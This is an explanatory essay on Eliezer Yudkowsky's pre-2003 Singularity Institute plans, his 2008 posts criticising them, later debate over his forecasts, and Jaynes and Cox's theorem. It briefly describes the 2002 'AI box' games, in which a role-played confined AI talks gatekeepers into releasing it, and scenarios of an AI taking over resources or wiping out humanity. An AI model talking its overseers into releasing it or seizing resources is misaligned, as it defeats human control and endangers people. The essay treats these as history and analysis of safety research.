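# Yudkowsky's "My Bayesian Enlightenment" (2008) and the break with the early Singularity Institute

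## What did Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute plan before 2003?

In October 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, published *My Bayesian Enlightenment* on the blog Overcoming Bias. It is the last of fourteen posts about Yudkowsky's mistakes as a young AI theorist, as listed in the Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences*. It describes how a book on probability by the physicist E. T. Jaynes led Yudkowsky to throw out all their old theories of how to build an AI. The post barely describes those theories, but much of what Yudkowsky wrote about them at the time survives, as do early statements from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 to build such an AI. The institute has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

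Four terms recur in these documents. The Singularity, as Yudkowsky used the word, is the technological creation of an intelligence greater than human. The institute took the name from the centre of a black hole, where physicists' models break down. According to an institute text reproduced in the blog entry *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), our model of the future breaks down in the same way once the future contains minds smarter than ours. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can reason across the whole range of tasks that humans can. A seed AI, a term that LessWrong's *Seed AI* page credits to Yudkowsky, is an AGI that starts below the human level and redesigns itself, each time using the added intelligence to redesign itself again. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name both for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity and for the study of how to build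 one.

### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) to several mailing lists on 1 January 2000, at the age of twenty. The plan rests on a forecast about a rival technology, molecular nanotechnology, which enthusiasts imagined would build objects atom by atom and could copy itself. Yudkowsky expected powerful organisations to develop its military uses at full speed, and thought the resulting war might well kill everyone.

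Yudkowsky worked out how much time was left by estimating when each technology would arrive without a special effort to speed it up. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020, and the uploading of human minds into computers at 2040. At that pace, AI would come ten years too late and uploading thirty. Uploading was also harder to speed up, whereas AI was easy to invest in. The target was therefore a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky was explicit that this was a deadline and not the most likely date.

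An appendix describes the general method, which is to list the possible futures, give each a value, estimate its probability under every available action, multiply values by probabilities, and choose the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity; for another action, the chances are 20% and 45%. Yudkowsky gave no values for the two outcomes, and the choice depends on them. If the Singularity counts as 1 and the war as 0, the first action wins by 0.50 to 0.45. If the war counts as −1, the second wins by 0.25 to 0.20. This is ordinary expected-utility reasoning, which usually accompanies Bayesian probability. Yet Yudkowsky never did such calculations, on the grounds that any thinking mathematics can capture is "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence", a view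 that is hard to square with the later enthusiasm for Jaynes.

Yudkowsky was unsure how a superintelligence would treat humanity. In a March 1999 message, quoted by Brown (1999) in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Yudkowsky called it "a fifty-fifty coinflip". By October the estimate was between 10% and 60%, as Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Re: >H: The next 100 months*. Yudkowsky favored going ahead because every other path looked worse, and wrote in the plan, "I don't think we can afford to be picky" about what kind of Singularity we get.

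Not everyone on the mailing lists accepted this. Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, answered that nanotechnology was fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, and that minds beyond human comprehension were the larger threat. Den Otter proposed fleeing to Mars and delaying the Singularity until one could become superintelligent oneself, which is not a plan humanity as a whole could follow. Still, the objection calls into question a premise Yudkowsky needed, that the builders can do little to improve the odds. If they can do a lot, an AI built in a hurry may be much worse than one built slowly.

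Yudkowsky held that premise in 1999. "You *cannot* design a controllable self-modifying system", Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Re: IA vs. AI (vs. humanity)*. He added that a "bad" AI that posed a serious threat should be fairly hard to design, because an AI with badly wired motives would not reach superintelligence. He showed the same attitude in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his first long text on how to build a seed AI. Its contents list, given in the 1998 announcement *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, includes the heading "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", a reference to the fixed rules of conduct that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's stories. So the plans made before 2000 left the question of what the AI would want to the AI itself, rather than quite overlooking it.

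### Spreading the work across an industry

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget to write. *The Plan to Singularity* therefore divides the work. Volunteers would write a core architecture, Aicore, as open-source software, the way programmers had written Linux. Companies would build products on it, and the resulting AI industry would bring in money, programmers and computing power at the pace of the early Web. Finally, a dedicated team paid by a nonprofit "Singularity Institute" would build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers.

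The building block of Aicore was the "domdule", short for "domain module", which would let the AI think about one kind of thing, such as a company's cash flow. Each domdule would have to represent its domain in data structures, notice simple facts such as similarities and sequences, understand how those facts bore on the AI's goals, and invent a design that met a given goal. General skills would carry over between domdules, so an AI that had learned to look for anomalies in another domain could, after some practice, look for them in the company's accounts.

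The first customers were to be programmers. Yudkowsky wrote that humans have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", so a module for source code could help to find bugs and make software cheaper. It would also be a step towards an AI that rewrites its own code. The model for this plan was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had worked in fields from game-playing to chip design. Yudkowsky considered it the only real attempt so far at an artificial mind.

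Yudkowsky guessed that about $100,000 would start the work and that $300,000 would fund it for three years, with one programmer working on a new language and Yudkowsky working on Aicore. Neither existed yet, and the first version of Aicore was "simply an idea" that needed perhaps a month of thought to become a design.

Yudkowsky also described how he hoped the plan would end, in an October 1999 timeline called *>H: The next 100 months*. In it, the institute starts its seed AI on 8 January 2008. The program begins to rewrite itself wholesale at nine in the morning and has nanotechnology spreading through the atmosphere by eleven. The Singularity occurs at two in the afternoon, with "No time to panic", and the timeline includes no step where anyone checks the AI's goals.

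### The institute and its first stated purpose

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By September Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the plan obsolete. In a note at the top, he explained that the institute did not currently intend to develop its AI as open source, that the AI industry might prove unnecessary, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages.

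The reason was greater confidence. That May, Yudkowsky had announced a second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived" (*SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*). A better theory meant that fewer people and less money might be enough. The open-source strategy remained a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

The other change concerned Friendliness. The institute was already addressing the subject in 2000, so Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, in a saved copy, is about half right in saying that the institute was founded to accelerate AI and turned to its risks in 2005. Timelines records that on its tax returns for 2000 to 2006, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". American charities file these returns after the year they cover, so the wording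 may date from some months after the founding. But the institute's introductory page is from October 2000, and a satirical Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, quotes it at length. On that page, the institute said it intended to build "a true general intelligence", asked whether transhumans would be friendly to humanity, and answered yes for its own design: "if we didn't believe that, the Singularity Institute would not exist".

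The institute was still in a hurry. On the same page it expected its AI to pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding. When someone asked in September 2000 whether the institute meant to study the Singularity or to promote a belief system, Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence" (quoted in Atkins, 2000, *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...*). There was some tension in this, because the 1999 argument for speed had relied on the idea that design choices hardly affect how a superintelligence treats us. If, as the institute now held, its own design would make the AI friendly, then a mistake in that design could lose everything, and working fast makes mistakes more likely. But the institute still feared nanotechnology, which was a reason to hurry, and for the time being that fear outweighed the risk of mistakes.

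In April 2001 the institute gained tax-exempt status and began taking donations. It was also starting to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects", according to a notice on the Foresight Institute's page *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. Its long-term purpose was still to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI.

### Flare

The institute's early plan included creating a programming language called Flare. It launched the project in July 2001, with the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin as leader. According to the launch message, *Fwd: flare announcement* (2001), Myshkin hoped the work would speed up the institute's AI project.

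Flare was designed around "annotative" programming. It would represent both programs and data as XML, a text format of nested, labelled elements, much as the older AI language LISP represents both as lists. Anyone can add a sub-element to an XML element without breaking what is already there, so a Flare program could attach notes to any object, including pieces of program code. On the project page, the Singularity Institute (2001) said that a language that its own programs can easily modify would let the AI "introspect and tinker with its own source code", which is the basic operation of a seed AI.

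The institute had large hopes for the language. It headed the foreword of *Goals of Flare* (2001) "Earth needs Flare" and expected to solve problems that no other language could realistically handle. It was more sober about the schedule. In mid-2001 the team was still working on the specification and hoped to write its first line of code in late August. If Flare was not ready when work on the AI began, which the institute thought likely, the programmers would start in Python, an existing language. (The institute cancelled Flare in 2003.)

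### *Creating Friendly AI*

The institute's main statement on goals, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, appeared on 15 June 2001 and ran to some 280 pages. In it, Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI by its results, as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. The definition covers every AI past that point, including those far beyond the human level, so a solution may not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such a solution would fail once the AI improved itself. Designers also should not count on restraining the AI by force.

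Yudkowsky instead proposed a goal system that gives the AI the goal of doing what is Friendly and leaves it to work out the rest. The design chapter opens with "cleanly causal" goal systems, in which an action has value only because the AI predicts it will lead to something the AI already values. An early example in the book, about an AI that runs a city's traffic, illustrates this. It is set on a planet where which side of the road to drive on is a violent political issue, with a party for the right (the Dexters) and a party for the left (the Sinisters).

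1. Both parties value human life, and so both want fewer traffic accidents. The AI takes this as its goal.
2. The parties differ over a fact. Dexters believe that driving on the right minimises accidents, Sinisters that driving on the left does. Evidence can settle this.
3. The AI joins the goal to the best-supported belief and derives the action. If driving on the right causes fewer accidents, it directs cars to the right.
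4. If the evidence changes, the action changes with it and the goal stays as it was.

The programmers never write a rule about left or right. Yudkowsky required that real designs, not only ideal ones, work without anyone having to tell the AI what to do in every possible situation. A programmer's mistake about the facts then does limited damage, because the AI can correct it.

The traffic example supposes that everyone agrees on what matters, so it avoids the harder case of a mistake about the goal. Yudkowsky saw this difficulty, and wrote that a real Friendly AI should be sensitive to what its programmers intended and should not blindly follow a definition "that has outlived the intent of the programmers". Much of the later design work addressed this problem, under headings such as "External Reference Semantics", "Shaper/Anchor Semantics" and "Causal Validity Semantics".

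Yudkowsky also responded to a sceptic's scenario in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and it turns the solar system into computer hardware to do so. Yudkowsky replied that the story frightens us because we all recognise the act as unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood the complexity behind that judgement might need no crude safeguards. The reply is fair, but it assumes that someone can build such an AI, which is nearly all of the difficulty.

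The design already included Bayes's rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis according to how strongly it predicted the evidence. One section is titled "Bayesian Reinforcement". In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky recalls that in 2001 he saw the rule as "a really neat tool", one among many.

### Waiting for money in 2002

Yudkowsky kept developing the theory, and in April 2002 announced a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), written for a book on artificial general intelligence that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. It divides a mind into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. It treats intelligence as a large system of specialised, interdependent processes. In March and July Yudkowsky also ran two "AI box" experiments, playing a confined AI that tries to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out,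 and both gatekeepers gave in. Two informal games are weak evidence, but the results were consistent with the warning against relying on confinement.

The organisation was still getting established in 2002. It appointed a volunteer coordinator in September and opened a mailing list for volunteers in October. Money also influenced the choice of AI over other routes to the Singularity. In a message of 9 December 2002, which a commenter reproduces under the 2008 post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky wrote that they would gladly see research into enhancing human intelligence, but that it would take at least a hundred million dollars a year to get started. He added that humanity was not paying enough attention to support that, "and Moore's Law goes on ticking".

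In that same post, Yudkowsky recalls that until late 2002 he built careful arguments for going "forward at full speed" and was reluctant to give up being able to say "I'm ready to start coding." He was writing six years later, when he thought the plans would have ended in disaster, but the older documents support his account. In 2000 the institute tied its timetable to funding, and in 2001 it described the AI's first code as still to be written. It had a theory of intelligence, a design for the AI's goals and a programming language in preparation, and it planned to start programming once it had the money.

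## What did Yudkowsky later say was wrong with those plans?

By the end of 2002 Yudkowsky no longer thought he was ready to program an AI. He explained why in the autumn of 2008, in a series of blog posts that readers call the Coming of Age posts. In them he writes about his younger selves almost as other people and labels them by year ("Eliezer1997", "Eliezer2001"). He was working from memory, and in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) he admits that he can't stand reading his old writing and isn't sure what order things happened in. Documents from the time support most of his account, but not all of it.

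### Why a superintelligence had to be right

The oldest mistake was an argument from 1997, when Yudkowsky believed that any superintelligence would work out what is right, better than humans could, and do it. If life has no meaning, he argued, every outcome has a utility of zero, so that possibility doesn't affect the decision. If life does have meaning, a superintelligence would find it and act on it. He concluded that building one was right whatever the odds that life has meaning.

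Yudkowsky criticised this reasoning in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and *That Tiny Note of Discord*, which GreaterWrong (2008) dates to 19 and 23 September. Some invented numbers help show where it fails. Suppose there is a 50% chance that life has meaning, and that if it does, building a superintelligence is worth 100 and not building it is worth 50. The expected value of each choice then depends on what we assume it is worth if life has no meaning.

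| Value of the outcomes if life has no meaning | Total for building | Total for not building |
|---|---|---|
| 0 either way | 50 | 25 |
| 100 either way | 100 | 75 |
| 0 with a superintelligence, 80 without | 50 | 65 |

Building wins by 25 in both of the first two rows, so the choice of zero makes no difference. A case has no effect on the decision whenever all its outcomes are rated equally, whether at 0 or at 100. The argument depends on that equality, which doesn't follow from "life has no meaning". In the last row, no moral truth binds every possible mind, but people would still rather live than die, and an AI that finds nothing worth doing has no reason to spare them. Here not building wins, and the odds matter again. With these values, building is better only if the chance of meaning is above about 62%.

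The hidden premise is that humans use "right" to mean whatever would compel any mind at all. If that were so, nothing would be right or wrong in a world without universally compelling arguments, and Yudkowsky could have ignored the possibility of such a world. But people don't use the word that way. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill a child doesn't stop thinking so on learning that some conceivable mind wouldn't be persuaded. And if some strange argument did compel every mind to count grains of sand forever, we would hardly conclude that counting sand was right.

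The argument also helps to explain an apparent contradiction in Yudkowsky's account. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he writes that he early on treated any movement toward superintelligence as "a pure good without a hint of danger". Yet in March 1999 he had called humanity's prospects under a superintelligence a coinflip. Both can be true if he thought a superintelligence that wiped us out would be right to do so, as the 1997 argument implies. But the 2008 sentence oversimplifies what he expected to happen to people.

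### Refusing to define intelligence

The young Yudkowsky also deliberately avoided defining intelligence. He had seen AI researchers define it as something like "logical reasoning", build a simple theorem-prover, and claim to have implemented intelligence. He wanted a mind that could build nanotechnology, and feared that a wrong definition would distract him from that goal. He distrusted mathematics for a similar reason. Many projects had stuck to elegant equations and produced only toy systems, so he concluded that no neat equation would capture real intelligence. By 2000 he allowed one exception, Bayes's rule. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* (2008) he remarks that this exception either makes the mistake less serious or shows that he should have doubted the whole generalisation.

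It was one of his best mistakes because, expecting no simple answer, he read cognitive psychology, neuroanatomy and evolutionary biology instead of rushing to implement his first bright idea. He concluded that what you end up doing "screens off the clever reason why you're doing it". Once he had studied those fields, it hardly mattered that his reason for studying them was bad. He concedes that luck played a large part, because nobody would be reading him if his bad reasons had led to a dead end.

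It was also one of the worst, because "informal" sometimes means "held to low standards". Yudkowsky still thinks he could not have written the right definition at the time. Before people knew about molecules, they were better off calling fire "that orangey-bright thing" than inventing a false definition. His mistake was drawing firm conclusions from such informal descriptions, and the belief that a superintelligence would surely do right is a fair example. He had reached part of this diagnosis well before 2008. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2004), a mailing-list message apparently by Yudkowsky, he recalls that he used to call transhuman intelligence an absolute departure from human prediction, "but that was when intelligence was a sacred mystery to me".

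One benefit he claims is that he learned from neuroanatomy to divide a mind into parts such as the visual cortex, and so avoided the usual mistake of a "stock-market trading module". That fits badly with his plan of January 2000, which included a module for a company's cash flow. But he modeled the source-code module in the same plan on the visual cortex, so perhaps he had partly absorbed the lesson.

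### The slow retreat of 2000 to 2002

In 2000 Yudkowsky began to study how to give an AI a morality, but he didn't yet think he had been wrong. He added Friendly AI as insurance in case life turned out to have no meaning, a possibility his 1997 argument had dismissed. This fallback helped by letting him doubt the old argument without feeling that his doubt doomed the world. It also let him concede the point gradually, admitting a 10% chance that he had been wrong and then a 20% chance, without ever having to say "oops".

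As a result, most of the strategy survived. He gave up the open-source project, but he kept rehearsing his arguments that governments can't sensibly restrain new technologies, and he still thought of scientific openness as good and secrecy as bad. Above all, he stayed in a hurry: "The clock is ticking, gotta move now!" In 2008 he thought he should have done what he calls "Halt, Melt, and Catch Fire", which means stopping completely, no longer relying on any belief that rested on the failed assumption, and thinking again from scratch. It is easier to see that huge changes are due after admitting one huge mistake than after admitting a string of small ones and patching the plan each time.

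Yudkowsky's real fault was probably failing to rethink his plans, not changing his beliefs gradually. Someone who gets evidence in small pieces should change their beliefs in small steps, but plans don't have to change in proportion to beliefs. Even a 10% chance that his AI would kill everyone should have made him work out the case for speed again from the start, but he repaired the old case instead. The institute's early statements fit this account well, since they promised a friendly design but kept the hurried timetable.

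### From human minds to optimization processes

Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* contained a mistake of another kind. He based his levels of organization on a description of human thinking and proposed no different ones for the AI. He nonetheless believed he had left human-like AI behind, because he regarded the human mind as a hack that natural selection had thrown together.

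A reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that Yudkowsky's view of AI seemed much like his view of intelligence in general, and asked whether he was keeping too close to the human pattern. Yudkowsky called the alternative a "Completely Alien Mind Design" and replied that it was probably too hard for human engineers, who couldn't understand anything so alien while they were building it. In 2008 he called this an excuse. He argued that people who truly understand how something works can usually rebuild it in almost any shape, while people who don't understand flight suppose that a flying machine needs feathers. If he could imagine only a humanlike AI, that was a sign that he didn't yet know what made human intelligence work.

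A science-fiction story he was trying to write changed his mind. While working on the chapter, he had contrasted human intelligence, which looks ahead and tries things out in imagination, with natural selection, which is blind and has to try everything out in reality. With only these two examples, he saw them as opposites. The story gave him a third, a device that neither thinks nor evolves, like the one he elsewhere calls an Outcome Pump. It fixes an outcome through a physical effect that reaches back in time. If C is bound to happen, then so is B, which leads to C, and so is A, which leads to B. If the device guarantees that a certain ship reaches port, for example, then the crew must have turned up for work and the storm must have passed to the north, although nobody arranged either.

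A human planner, natural selection and the device all squeeze the future into a small region of what was possible. Yudkowsky called anything that does this an optimization process. He argues that this differs from the familiar idea that intelligence means achieving goals, because the word "goal" makes us picture someone who wants something. We then naturally ask whether an AI would be wise enough to choose better goals, or would realise that its programmers had meant something else. Nobody would ask this about the device, which just brings about an outcome.

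Yudkowsky now pictured an AI in the same way. It takes in information, uses a model to link possible actions to outcomes, ranks the outcomes by a utility function, and acts to bring about the highest-ranked ones. With a different utility function, the same machinery aims for different outcomes. Nothing in it pushes towards what humans would call right unless the utility function does.

He then realized that his 1997 design, so far as it was coherent enough to do anything, would have turned everything within its reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use", and wiped out humanity for no purpose. He doesn't spell out the steps, but presumably an AI still looking for its purpose has reason to collect means that would serve any purpose, and if it never finds one, it never makes anything else. In 2001 he had recommended Friendly AI just to be sure.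 Now he thought that his old design would definitely have killed everyone, and that he had missed this "for six damned years".

In the comments, a reader named Roko objected to the idea, arguing that not every mind is a utility maximizer. Roko gave the example of a world with two states, A and B, and a program that switches between them forever. No ranking of the states explains this behaviour, since a maximizer that preferred A would stay in A. Another commenter suggested giving a utility of 1 to the history in which the states alternate and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that this would make every agent trivially a utility maximizer, because one can always write a function that rewards exactly what the agent did. Yudkowsky agreed that humans aren't expected-utility maximizers but still held to the idea.

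Roko was right that the statement "this system maximizes some utility function" predicts nothing by itself, and that anyone who expects advanced AIs to become maximizers needs a further argument. The verdict on the 1997 design rests on weaker assumptions: the system is powerful, it steers hard towards some outcome, and nothing makes that outcome good for people.

### Good arguments for a bad risk

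In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates this realization to late 2002 and describes his reaction. He had once persuaded another would-be AI builder that no fitness measure would make an evolved AI safe, and the man had lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought that response was too proud because it made the man so important. He also refused to reassure himself that there had never been any danger because no code had been written, since he had, he writes, "proposed and intended to build the gun".

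His error had been to treat an argument for taking a risk as if it were protection against it. His reasons for tolerating the chance of a fundamental mistake may have been good, but they didn't make the AI any safer. If waiting leaves a 30% chance that nanotechnology kills everyone, and going ahead leaves a 20% chance that the AI does, then going ahead is the better choice. But if the AI's true chance of killing everyone is 99%, the same reasoning is fatal, and the person doing it can't notice, because the 20% was a guess by someone who didn't know how minds work. As Yudkowsky puts it, if you don't know the rules, "you cannot model the penalty of ignorance".

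Comparing himself with rivals had misled him in a similar way, because even the best project available can be nowhere near good enough. AI builders often argue that if they slow down for safety, a more careless project will finish first. Yudkowsky used to make this argument himself, but came to suspect that people who make it imagine losing the race much more vividly than they imagine making a mistake themselves.

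Yudkowsky's new rule was not to proceed "until I know positively that the ground is safe". This goes further than the lesson about arguments. Sometimes there is no safe ground and waiting is also a gamble, as he had believed about nanotechnology. One commenter noted that you can take the best possible course and still die. The strict rule makes sense only if you also accept his claim, in the same post, that working designs are a tiny fraction of all possible designs, so an AI built by guesswork will almost certainly fail. Anyone who doubts this claim can accept everything he writes about risk and still think that some projects should go ahead on incomplete knowledge. The self-copying nanotechnology that had been his original reason to hurry did not arrive in 2010, so waiting did no harm on that count.

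### Do the old errors count against Yudkowsky now?

By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and that the most people could hope for was to "die with dignity". In June of that year, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) urged readers of the Effective Altruism Forum not to give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other smart people who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel listed forecasts that he thought dramatic and overconfident, and acknowledged that he had cherry-picked them. The two he considered fairly clear-cut, both from before the break, were the forecast of imminent nanotechnological catastrophe and the institute's expectation that its AI would surpass humans in about 2008 or 2010.

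Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast was bad, but people often repeat it in a stronger form than he gave it. In The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), the reviewer says he claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". In the essay that Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky gave 2010 as his guess for when the technology would arrive. He thought that it would be powerful enough to destroy the planet and that deliberate misuse was virtually certain, but he allowed for several rounds of war and recovery and set no date for extinction.

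Garfinkel's sharper complaint is that the confessions, as he remembered them, explain why Yudkowsky took so long to fear AI, but not why he had been so sure of his forecasts. This is largely fair. Yudkowsky doesn't confess to getting any date wrong, and nearly every lesson he draws is a reason to be more afraid of AI. He had some excuse for not mentioning dates in 2008, when 2010 was still in the future. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, he does warn against overconfidence in general, writing that one should draw no firm conclusions from informal reasoning, however inescapable it seems. A critic could fairly hold his later certainty to that standard.

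Several people replied that the examples were too old to matter, and one compared them to a dumb high-school essay. Garfinkel later answered that very few people of Yudkowsky's age at the time decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation, and devote years of their working life to the problem. A commenter under Garfinkel's post counted this in Yudkowsky's favour, arguing that it is better to act on an unusual belief than to hold it and do nothing. That argument defends Yudkowsky's character more than his calibration, because acting on the belief also shows how confident he was.

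Another commenter objected to Garfinkel's statement that Yudkowsky had made such predictions "at each stage" of his career, because both clear-cut examples came from the same early stage. The objection is mostly right, and Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported his overall claim about deference. But the second example extends beyond that stage. By Garfinkel's dating, Yudkowsky still thought in 2005 that a very small and brilliant team might build an AGI using a deeper successor to the theory in the 2002 chapter. That was after his realization in late 2002, so he had changed his mind about the danger without losing much confidence in his own approach.

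Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong conclusion. For someone breaking new ground, Ngo wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and readers most need such a person to help them decide which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel replied that someone can be an innovative thinker without having reliable probabilities, and that it matters a great deal whether the risk is 5% or 99%. The early history gives some support to both views. The institute took up Friendliness years before it became a field of research, but it badly misjudged how soon its AI would arrive.

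Yudkowsky did not have time to check Garfinkel's post before it appeared, but he had already discussed his 1999 forecasts in an imaginary dialogue about AI timelines. The dialogue mentions a "teenaged futurist" who expected a seed AI to take off in 2020 and a nanotechnological war before 2015. Yudkowsky admits that the futurist was plainly wrong. He adds that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on such dates, and that his own failure doesn't prove that nobody else can do better. This answers the charge that he hides his failed forecasts, but not Garfinkel's main question, which is whether the habit of mind behind the nanotechnology forecast is also behind the later near-certainty about AI.

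## What does "My Bayesian Enlightenment" argue, and does the argument hold?

After describing what was wrong with his old plans, Yudkowsky turned to the standard that replaced them in the last of the posts, *My Bayesian Enlightenment*. The post, which Read the Sequences reprints, opens with a puzzle about a mathematician's children rather than with AI.

### The mathematician's children

A mathematician you meet on the street tells you that she has two children and that at least one is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys? Yudkowsky answered 1/2. The well-known answer, 1/3, is the answer to a slightly different puzzle.

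Bayes's rule shows why. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the total probability of the evidence across all hypotheses. If each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, the priors are 1/4 for two boys, 1/2 for one of each and 1/4 for two girls.

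In the usual version, you ask the mathematician whether at least one of her two children is a boy, and she says yes. A mother of two boys or of a boy and a girl would say yes, so the probability of two boys is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. In Yudkowsky's version, she volunteers that at least one is a boy. A mother of a boy and a girl could instead have said "at least one is a girl", so she mentions the boy only half the time, and the probability of two boys is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2.

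Commenters on the post objected that the mother might come from a culture that prizes sons, or might simply have said "one of each". A general formula covers both objections. If a mother of two boys makes the remark with probability a, and a mother of one of each makes it with probability b, the probability that both children are boys is a/(a + 2b). Other things she might have said matter only if they change the ratio of a to b. A preference for mentioning sons moves the answer back towards 1/3. One reader posted a simulation that seemed to prove Yudkowsky wrong, but a year later someone noticed that the program had mothers of two girls claiming to have a boy.

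When Yudkowsky first gave this answer, someone told him that it was the Bayesian one and that orthodox statistics gives 1/3. This person said that orthodox statisticians only exclude the cases that the remark rules out, because the chance of her saying one thing or another is too subjective to estimate. Yudkowsky replied that they were then assuming a chance of 1. He was right, but the story is a poor argument against frequentism, the orthodox view, which treats probabilities only as long-run frequencies of repeatable events. A frequentist can imagine many such meetings and count how often the mathematician who volunteers this remark has two sons. The count depends on how mothers choose their remarks, and if they choose as Yudkowsky supposed, the answer is one half. As one commenter pointed out, the person who insisted on 1/3 had made a mistake. Both schools accept Bayes's rule, which is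 a theorem. They differ when nobody knows how the mother chooses her remark, because a Bayesian will still assign a probability to how she chooses, while a strict frequentist should decline to answer.

### From a tool to a law

Yudkowsky describes two discoveries that he does not call his Bayesian enlightenment. The first was that he was a Bayesian. He found the idea obvious and went little further than Bayes's rule. The second was the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that people's judgements depart from probability theory in systematic ways. He came across their results on a web page made from a slide presentation, and was so startled that he emailed its author to ask whether the experiment was real. The author sent him a scan of a 1973 paper. Later Emil Gilliam, the reader who had questioned Yudkowsky's humanlike AI designs, bought him a book of such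 research. He writes that this helped, "but not all the way there".

The book that "did the trick" was Jaynes's *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (1995). It presents the rules of probability as the only consistent rules for reasoning from incomplete information, whatever the subject, and treats frequentist methods as special cases. Jaynes complains that frequentists have to pick their methods by intuition, and that each method works in the small area it was invented for but gives absurd results in extreme cases.

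Yudkowsky was struck by how Jaynes dealt with paradoxes. Jaynes would reach the same answer by several legitimate routes, then find the bad step in someone else's conflicting answer. One of his short examples is the probability that a whole number is even. If you list the numbers in the usual order, half of any long stretch are even. But if you list them with two odd numbers after each even one (2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 6, 9, 11 and so on), every number still appears, yet only a third of any long stretch are even. Jaynes concluded that the question has no answer until you specify how the infinite list grows out of finite ones.

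Until then, Yudkowsky had treated Bayes's rule as one technique among many, which he could use or not. He came to see it as a law that applies whether or not you use it. If you approximate it because the exact calculation takes too much computation, you do less well than you could have, even if the approximation was necessary.

### Cox's theorem

Jaynes's claim that the rules are unique rests on a theorem that the physicist R. T. Cox published in 1946. In a draft chapter, *The Quantitative Rules* (1994), Jaynes gives its starting points as three broad demands: that real numbers represent degrees of plausibility, that the system agree qualitatively with common sense, and that it be consistent. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, spells out what a proof needs:

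- The plausibility of a statement, given what you know, is a single real number.
- Plausibilities respect ordinary logic, so that equivalent statements get the same number.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and doesn't rise when A becomes more plausible.
- The available values leave no gaps, and three statements can take any combination of them.
- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and that of A given B. It varies smoothly with both and rises when either rises.

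The proof depends on the last requirement. You can use the combining function, F, to work out the plausibility of "A and B and C" by joining A to B first or by joining B to C first. The statement is the same either way, so the results must agree, and F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). Every smooth, increasing function with this property is multiplication on some scale. That yields the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). A similar argument about "not" yields P(not A) = 1 − P(A). Bayes's rule follows from writing the product rule with A and B in each order, equating the two and dividing. Any system that meets the requirements is therefore probability theory, perhaps with its numbers on a different scale.

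*A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (1999), exposed a gap in the usual proofs. Halpern built a set of beliefs about twelve possibilities that nearly match ordinary probabilities, except that two of the weights are shifted by a tiny amount, δ. The beliefs have a smooth, increasing F and satisfy the rule for "not". But combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in one order gives 3/19, as multiplication would, and in the other order gives (3 − δ)/19, so no rescaling turns these beliefs into probabilities. The two results can differ because, with only twelve possibilities, no three statements have exactly those plausibilities in a chain. The fourth requirement in the list closes this gap, but no finite set of possibilities can meet it.

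Cox was more careful than Halpern first thought. Paul Snow pointed out that Cox had explicitly assumed that the order of combination never matters, and announced in *counterexample to cox* (1999) that Halpern had acknowledged this. Halpern corrected the record in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, but thought the correction made matters worse, because the assumption is so strong that little more is needed to reach the conclusion.

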